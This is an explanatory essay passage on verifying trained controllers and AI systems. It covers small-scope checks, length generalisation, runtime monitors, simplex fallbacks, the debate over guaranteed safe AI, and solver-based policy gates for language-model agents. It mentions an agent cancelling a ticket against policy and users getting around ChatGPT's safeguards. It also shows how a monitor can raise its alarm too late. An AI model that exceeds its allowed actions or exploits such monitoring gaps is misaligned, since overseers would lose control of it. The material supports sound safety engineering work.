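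The search can also miss the hotel fault if it fixes the number of rooms and keys instead of setting a maximum. Every room must have at least one key, and the fault requires a room with three. With exactly three rooms and three keys, no room can have three. A search with up to three rooms and three keys finds the fault in a hotel with one room. Similarly, checking a vehicle with exactly thirty pedestrians doesn't cover the case of three.

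### Why a trained network may be different

Jackson's reason works best when a design handles a shape the same way wherever it occurs. Hand-written code usually does, because a loop applies the same instructions to the third element and the three-hundredth. A buffer that holds 256 entries and overflows at the 257th is one exception, but a programmer can find the number 256 in the code. Training adjusts a network's weights until the network performs well on the training data. If the data contain only small inputs, training does not require the network to handle large ones the same way.

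The smallest input on which a network fails can depend on a single trained number. The vehicle that brakes if the average distance to all detected pedestrians is at most 31 metres can fail to brake for a nearby person when there are four pedestrians, but not when there are three. If training had set the threshold at 39 metres, the vehicle would brake correctly with up to 28 pedestrians and could fail with 29. For example, one person at 11.9 metres and 28 at 40 metres have an average distance of 39.03 metres, so the vehicle would not brake. The fault is the same at both thresholds, since distant pedestrians raise the average despite one being nearby, but the smallest counterexample is about seven times as large at 39 metres.

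Training also tends to remove faults in the small cases that a bounded check covers. If a controller trained on scenes with four robots often caused collisions in them, its developers would train it further or change it. The remaining faults are therefore more likely to appear only with five or more robots, and a check limited to four would miss them.

### More agents than in training

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a policy trained with four robots kept a high success rate with up to eight. The rate fell steeply beyond ten robots and reached zero at eighteen. Checking the policy with up to eight robots would have given little warning of this failure. A hand-written planner did worse and failed completely at thirteen robots. Planners of this type search for collision-free paths, so it may have run out of time.

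The drones in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raced against at most four opponents during training. The best policies, trained against a varied league of opponents, completed only 56% of races with eight drones. Averaged over all race sizes, they crashed in 23% of cases, compared with 78% for policies trained alone.

The racing experiment also showed that faults can depend on which agents are present as well as how many. Drones from the same training run avoided each other almost perfectly, but the researchers found that the drones had adapted to those particular partners. A check that uses identical copies of one controller, as parameterised verification does, would miss this kind of fault.

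Other policies performed well with more agents than they were trained with. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that policies trained only on scenes with four agents achieved strong results with six and eight. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025), vehicles trained at one traffic density had about the same success rate at lower and higher densities.

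Increasing a system's size sometimes makes one requirement harder to meet but not another. The policy in *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026) had no collisions at any number of agents, but its success rate fell from 88% to 68% as the number grew. The agents that arrived first filled the space around the goals, and a safety layer kept the others out until time ran out. A check with few agents would have given the right impression about collisions but could have been misleading about whether every agent arrives in time.

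These experiments measured success rates in sample runs, so the policies that generalised well may still have rare faults with eight robots. The policies that failed might also have had rare faults with two or three robots, which an exhaustive search could have found. The experiments therefore show that good average performance at small sizes is a poor guide to performance at larger ones, but they don't directly refute the small-scope hypothesis. Refuting it would take a controller that passes an exhaustive check at small sizes and then fails at a larger one. The averaging network shows that such controllers can exist, but not how common they are.

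### Longer inputs than in training

Sequence models are easier to test in this way because the correct answer is often known for inputs of any length. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026), researchers trained transformers to copy random strings of up to 50 symbols, a task that a short loop in ordinary code can do at any length. The transformers copied short strings almost perfectly, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a length that differed from model to model, and accuracy below that length did not predict the collapse.

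How accurate a model remains on longer inputs depends partly on the task. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) compares three tasks called FIRST, MAJORITY and INDEX, whose names suggest reading off the first symbol, finding the most common one, and looking one up by its position. The researchers trained small transformers on inputs of up to 51 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 511. The models remained accurate on FIRST and fairly accurate on MAJORITY. They could learn INDEX at the trained lengths, but on longer inputs their accuracy was much closer to chance. In one series of tests in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), accuracy fell to chance or barely above it on inputs twice as long as the longest in training.

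*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) connects such differences to the structure of the task. The model has to track a state through a series of operations. In one class of tasks, exactly one operation leads from any given state to any other, as when turning a dial. Models trained on short series were almost perfect on much longer ones. In another class, many operations can lead from one state to the same next state, as when shuffling cards and following a single card. On these tasks, the models could handle series only a constant factor longer than those they were trained on. The researchers then had the model label series twice as long and trained it on its own answers. After several rounds, it did as well as on the easier tasks.

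*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) found that continued training eventually made transformers worse on inputs longer than those they were trained on. With weight decay, which keeps weights small, performance on long inputs peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps. Without it, the best result came at 44,000 steps, and the score on a benchmark for long inputs was 55% higher. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, also helped considerably. So an engineer who retrains a controller can't assume it will handle large inputs as well as the previous version did.

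*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) comes closest to a small-scope theorem for trained sequence models. Earlier work had proved that transformers generalise to longer inputs once the training inputs exceed some finite length, and this paper gives the first bounds on that length. Its proofs apply when short inputs can reproduce what happens inside the transformer on long ones, which is similar to Jackson's idea that a small instance contains the same shape as a larger one. But the bounds give only a qualitative estimate of how long the training inputs must be, so an engineer can't use them to decide when to stop checking a particular controller.

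### Sharing weights across objects

Designers can make a network behave more like a loop by using a graph network. It applies the same weights to every neighbouring object, so it can't learn one rule for the third pedestrian and another for the thirtieth.

The step that combines the messages from these objects can still depend on how many objects there are. The averaging vehicle, for example, treats all pedestrians alike but still fails. If it used the smallest distance instead of the average, any failure to brake for a nearby person would also occur with that person alone.

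Attention, which many graph networks use, is a weighted average. Suppose it gives the nearest pedestrian a score 5 higher than everyone else's. Softmax then gives that pedestrian about 148 times the weight of any other. This is 98% of the total weight among four pedestrians, but only half among 149.

In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a graph network with three agents and three obstacles. Safety rates stayed almost perfect in scenes with up to 21 agents or obstacles. The network only outputs where each agent should go next. A separate, hand-written controller then adjusts the agent's movements to keep a safe distance from other objects, including a braking margin that grows with the square of the closing speed. Under certain assumptions, the safety guarantee comes from this controller, not from the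 trained weights.

Knowing the structure also helps to choose the size of a check. Guo and colleagues' safety layer considers only a fixed number L of nearest objects, so it leaves none out when an agent has at most L neighbours. A check should therefore include at least L + 1 neighbours, even if L is larger than the number of agents in training.

### Letting the search grow

Without such a clue, engineers can start small and increase the scope until time runs out. Results from small scopes can speed up larger searches. *Parallel bounded verification of alloy models by tranScoping* (2014) compares, at small scopes, ways of dividing an Alloy problem among processors, and uses the results to choose one for larger scopes. This method completed some checks that had been infeasible for years.

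For a trained controller, the search should at least go beyond the largest size in the training data, but this may take too much computation. If every robot has its own network, checking eleven robots over ten steps requires 110 network copies. Kouvaros and colleagues' direct check already timed out with six agents.

Simulation can reach much larger sizes than exhaustive checking, though it can't prove safety. For hand-written code, a small exhaustive check often finds more faults with the same number of tests. Marinov and colleagues compared all inputs up to a given size with an equal number of random inputs drawn from a range one size larger. The random inputs revealed fewer faults in five of the ten programs and more in only two. Large simulations are more valuable for trained controllers, because sample runs with more agents than in training were enough to expose the failures of the mobile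 robots and the racing drones.

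## What a bounded check covers in an open-ended deployment

A safety proof for a vehicle establishes an "if … then" statement, and conditions on the street can make the "if" part false. For example, a bounded check might prove the following claim about the vehicle that brakes when it measures a gap of 13 metres or less.

If

- **start:** every pedestrian in the lane is at least 2 metres ahead when the trip begins,
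- **objects:** the lane contains at most three pedestrians and nothing else,
- **sensor:** the measured gap to the nearest pedestrian is off by at most 1 metre,
- **dynamics:** the vehicle covers 10 metres in a step, or none if it brakes, and pedestrians stand still,
- **controller:** the vehicle runs exactly the controller that the solver checked,
- **horizon:** the trip lasts at most 20 steps,

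then the vehicle stays at least 2 metres from every pedestrian at every step.

Any of these premises can fail on a real trip:

| Premise | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Someone is leaning on the bumper | The gap is 0 from the beginning |
| Objects | A cyclist rides towards the vehicle | The proof covers no cyclists |
| Sensor | Heavy rain adds 3 metres to a reading | At 11 metres the sensor reads 14, and the vehicle drives on to 1 metre |
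| Dynamics | The vehicle slides 4 metres on ice | It drives from 15 metres to 5, brakes, and stops at 1 metre |
| Controller | An update replaces the network | Nobody has checked the new one |
| Horizon | The trip goes on to step 21 | The proof covers only 20 steps |

The proof remains correct after any of these events, because an "if … then" statement with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. But the proof no longer gives anyone a reason to expect safety. The controller premise can fail even without an update, because the vehicle's computer rounds its numbers.

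### Large numbers and missing words

Some of these premises can be dropped. The earlier one-step check showed that if the gap is at least 2 metres, it is still at least 2 metres after the next step. A gap of at least 2 metres is therefore an inductive invariant, so the proof holds for any number of steps. It also holds for any number of pedestrians, because the others are all at least as far away as the nearest one. A larger sensor error requires only a higher braking threshold, which is 15 metres for an error of up to 3 metres.

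The formula has symbols for time, the number of people and measurement errors, even though these may have no known limit. It has no symbol for an object type that nobody named, and a larger scope doesn't add one, because it only adds elements to a structure. If the formula has no symbol for a horse or a hole in the road, a search with a thousand pedestrians will include neither.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows the danger of leaving a category out of a system's design. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver on board killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that its design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and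 an unknown object, and each time the category changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. The crash did not refute a formal proof, but a proof based on the same categories would have had the same gap, and checking more vehicles, bicycles and people at crosswalks would not have revealed it.

Engineers can add a catch-all type, "other object", with very weak assumptions. If such an object can appear anywhere and move up to 5 metres per step, it can reach a parked vehicle from 3 metres away, and the solver refutes every controller, including one that never moves. Stronger assumptions make a proof possible but leave some objects out. For example, if the type is assumed to include only objects at least 30 centimetres high, the proof doesn't cover a plank on the road.

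*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, argues that no amount of added detail can certify that a model is complete. Someone would have to show that the model represents every condition in the world that could affect the result. Any formal description of the world used to show this would itself be a model, so the same doubt would apply to it. Formalization can expose assumptions and narrow the gap between the model and the world, but it can't certify that the gap is closed. A model that is adequate today may also become inadequate when the world changes.

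### Declaring where the proof applies

The usual first remedy is to declare an operational design domain, the conditions under which the vehicle may drive. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sketches how this could work for an automated vehicle. The vehicle has to satisfy a full rulebook within a set of described scenarios and a smaller core specification outside them. The scenarios include models of road users, the surroundings, the weather and the vehicle's own parts. Dalrymple and colleagues expect experts to write some of these models and machine learning to supply others.

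Restricting the operating domain limits use, since a vehicle that may drive only on dry roads has to stay parked when it rains. A list of forbidden conditions also leaves out any that nobody thought of. The operator of a fenced warehouse can solve more of this problem by admitting only listed objects, which enforces the premise that nothing else is present, but a city can't do this on a public street.

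### Noticing that a premise has failed

Assumptions that can fail during a trip need to be checked while the vehicle is driving. Dalrymple and colleagues want automated vehicles to carry monitors that test the world model's assumptions and trigger a backup if one fails.

A monitor for the vehicle could compare distance readings. While the vehicle drives, the gap to a standing pedestrian shrinks by 10 metres per step. Each reading can be off by up to 1 metre, so consecutive readings should differ by 8 to 12 metres. Over three steps, the total change should be 28 to 32 metres. Any other result proves that a premise is false, but not which one.

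The monitor can raise the alarm too late. Suppose a pedestrian 34.5 metres away walks 1 metre per step towards the vehicle, so that the gap is 23.5 metres after one step and 12.5 after two. The sensor is exact at first but then reads 13.5 instead of 12.5. The readings have fallen by 11 and 10 metres, which is possible with a standing pedestrian, so the monitor raises no alarm. The vehicle drives on and ends up 1.5 metres from the pedestrian. If the sensor is exact again, the readings have now fallen by 33 metres in total, and the monitor raises the alarm. A useful proof therefore has to include a margin for the time the monitor takes to raise the alarm.

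This kind of monitor can react to things nobody named. A horse trotting towards the vehicle also makes the readings fall too fast. But if the sensor doesn't register a hole in the road, the readings stay normal until a wheel drops into it.

Other monitors check the controller's commands. Teuber and colleagues use ModelPlex to derive a monitor formula from a proven control envelope, the rule for which actions are safe in each state. For cruise control, the formula always permits full braking, but permits any other acceleration only if the gap and closing speed meet certain conditions. They verified networks against such formulas before deployment, but software can also check each command against the formula on the road. This check doesn't test the proof's assumption that the car ahead keeps a constant speed, which needs a separate monitor.

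Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system is safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ten decisions per second and ε at one in a million, this bound is about 96% for one hour of driving and practically 0 for a thousand hours. It is pessimistic, since most errors in a model don't cause an accident. The harder problem is to justify a value for ε, which has to include surprises that nobody has described.

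Dalrymple and colleagues say that after a million miles of test driving without an intervention, the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same domain. Yet if the true rate were one in a million, about 37% of such tests would still be free of failures. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. Even then, the estimate may stop being valid if human drivers get used to automated vehicles and drive more aggressively around them.

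### Handing over to a simpler controller

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can do something safe in response. Switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous, so Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller proposes actions and a simple baseline controller serves as a backup. Before carrying out a proposed action, the system checks whether the baseline controller could still recover afterwards. If not, the baseline controller takes over. This check needs to cover only the next few steps.

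In the pedestrian example, braking is the baseline. A gate that lets the vehicle continue only when the sensor reads more than 13 metres keeps it safe no matter which network proposes the commands, so there is no need to verify the network.

The gate still depends on the brakes, the sensor and the assumption that pedestrians stand still. On ice, the fallback fails along with the main controller. On a railway crossing, stopping is dangerous. A poor network also makes the gate intervene often, so the vehicle may make little progress.

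A second sensor helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two detectors each miss one person in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million cases. If fog blinds both, this happens far more often. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the backup to have its own world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

### Checking again after a change

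Retraining a network invalidates the controller premise, but dividing the proof well limits how much work engineers have to repeat. Daggitt and colleagues check that their network satisfies an inequality, and prove separately that any controller satisfying it keeps the car on the road. After retraining, engineers have to recheck only the inequality, which can take minutes or hours, judging by Teuber and colleagues' aircraft networks. If the car moves to a road where the wind can change twice as fast, engineers have to redo the proof that satisfying the inequality keeps the car on the road. This may require a stricter inequality and perhaps a new network.

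Someone also has to notice that the world has changed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period makes the proof easier and leaves less time for the premises to go out of date, but it requires more frequent checks and may interrupt operation.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

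*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* extends this approach from vehicles to AI systems in general. It proposes three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the specification relative to the model or bounds the probability of violating it. Its main argument is that testing can't provide such assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

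For parts of the world that are hard to predict, such as people, the paper suggests a model that allows a set of behaviours and a proof that covers all of them. The model of the pedestrian, who may walk in any direction up to a top speed, is a small example.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world, and notes that structural engineers use their models to obtain estimates, not guarantees. The bridge comparison therefore supports better theory more than it supports formal proof. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software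 would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the necessary models for the most serious threats. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. We also lack the data to start such a simulation. Researchers at Google needed years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of one brain.

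In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that the three-part design only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time analyzing the threats directly.

Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies that a world model can be useful without being exact. It has to include everything that could really happen, but it may include more. For example, one could show that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and finding that none can help the virus enter a cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a body.

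The example has the same weakness as the list of road users. Dickson mentions that someone could also cause harm by inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which a check of how viruses enter cells doesn't cover. The method is conservative about the routes to harm that it models but gives no assurance about others.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposes a way to avoid the biology in a comment on Ammann's reply. A safety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the synthesis machine would have to provably refuse all others. "This sequence is on the list" is a statement about the machine's input, so no model of the human body is necessary. The board still has to judge each sequence, and researchers have to wait for its approval. The proof also has to assume that nobody can tamper with the machine.

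The dispute is partly about what the advocates promise. Dickson takes them to promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe correctly answers that the specification may allow some probability of harm, but that probability still comes from the world model, so the doubt about the model remains.

Ammann concedes that the approach is better suited to areas science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains, than to those where results depend on individual people. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite such closed areas to show the work is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to show it is important. Another commenter asks what share of economically valuable work the provable tasks would make up. Ammann addresses the general worry by arguing that many narrow applications could together cover a lot, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit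 the damage from AI systems outside the scheme.

Hatfield-Dodds also remarks that a real guarantee would make run-time monitoring pointless, but this is true only of a guarantee without premises. A proof that rests on premises needs a monitor even when it is valid, as the example of the walking pedestrian shows. The catch-all object, however, supports Hatfield-Dodds's doubt that a model can be conservative enough for an open world and still allow useful proofs. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a model for a general AI system, and it is up to the advocates to do so.

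### What became of the British programme

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA originally planned to develop specialised AI for the approach and to demonstrate it on physical systems.

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the specialised AI work just before applications closed. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading model of the past year had exceeded expectations, and that general models would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for the specialised work to tools for modelling and proof.

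ARIA later also dropped a planned call for applications to physical systems, although existing projects continued. Its *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the programme's original aim was to show a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI. ARIA had assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, which proved false. The programme's applications now focus on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects.

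Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds another reason in the programme's thesis of May 2026. The hope in the original plan was for international agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now thinks timely agreement is less likely and wants to make society more resilient instead. Physical systems remain a later goal, and the thesis still describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup that engineers certify together.

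ARIA has moved to a field where the critics' objection is weaker, though it doesn't present this change as a concession to them. In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA argues that attacks through a network consist of bits sent through wires, so the ways in are limited. A program's input is a string of bits whatever the sender intends, but no list covers everything that can happen on a street.

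There is also evidence that formally verified software can withstand attack. An earlier programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, used verified components in real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board. According to Ammann, these components withstood professional attackers' attempts to break in.

AI has since made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. People still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Ammann similarly expects trust to concentrate in these parts, and the programme is funding ways to help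 people audit them.

### Policies for language-model agents

Language-model agents that book flights or manage orders act by calling tools, which are functions in other software. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes how these agents can break rules unnoticed. An airline's policy may forbid cancelling certain tickets, but the cancellation tool accepts any correctly formatted request. If the agent overlooks the rule, the tool cancels the ticket without reporting an error. Several systems now state such policies as logical formulas and check the agent's actions against them.

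*Soteria* (2026) checks a whole plan before it starts. For each step that calls a tool, it generates the condition

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v).

Here Σ(s) describes what holds at that point of the plan, the plan makes the call when g holds, and P(v) is what the tool requires of its arguments v. The program verifier Dafny then tries to prove the condition. *Soteria* also checks that the plan can't get stuck and that every possible run follows the policy. If a plan contains a smaller plan, *Soteria* relies on a contract that states what must hold before the smaller plan runs and what will hold after.

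Suppose an airline permits cancellation only if a ticket is refundable or the customer bought it within the last 24 hours. An agent plans to look up a booking and cancel it if it is refundable. A counterexample would need a ticket that is both refundable and non-refundable, so none exists, and the plan is safe for every booking. If the agent leaves out the refundability condition, a solver can return a counterexample, such as a non-refundable ticket bought 30 hours ago.

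Checking one proposed call is easier, because the details of the booking are already known. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into rules, verifies them in advance and uses those that pass to permit or block each call. Each decision takes microseconds and involves no language model. It relies only on facts from tool results and from what the user wrote, never on the agent's own claims. *NOMOS* also mentions earlier systems that give the policy to an SMT solver at each call, and others that translate agents' instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules, and check the result with a theorem prover.

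Solvers can also find errors in the tests used to evaluate agents. *MANTRA* (2026) builds benchmarks for agents and uses the SMT solver Z3 to search for contradictions between the rules for the tools and the checks that decide whether an agent complied. One such check requires an agent to look at the inventory before it assigns a warehouse picker. *MANTRA* encodes a fixed number of steps, as in bounded model checking. If step i calls a tool, the tool's precondition must hold at step i and its effects at step i + 1. If the rules and the checks conflict, the solver returns a sequence of calls that shows the conflict. If it finds no conflict, a longer sequence might still reveal one.

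These methods verify a rule set, a plan or a single action, but not the network that proposes the actions. As with the braking gate, this is their main advantage, because they can be used even when the network is far too large for any verifier. The network can still propose a permitted action that doesn't help the customer, or keep proposing calls that the gate blocks.

The guarantee also depends on an accurate translation of the policy and on true inputs. If the translation omits the 24-hour rule, the gate will correctly enforce a policy that lacks that rule. If a refund depends on a customer's unverified story, a false story can satisfy the formula.

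A fixed list of tools gives the verifier a complete list of the possible kinds of action, which it lacks on a street. This advantage shrinks when a tool accepts free text. A formula can limit who receives an email, but it can't easily express that the email must not mislead the reader. Ammann doesn't consider guaranteed safety a promising approach for chatbots because natural language is too open for anyone to specify formally what is safe to write.
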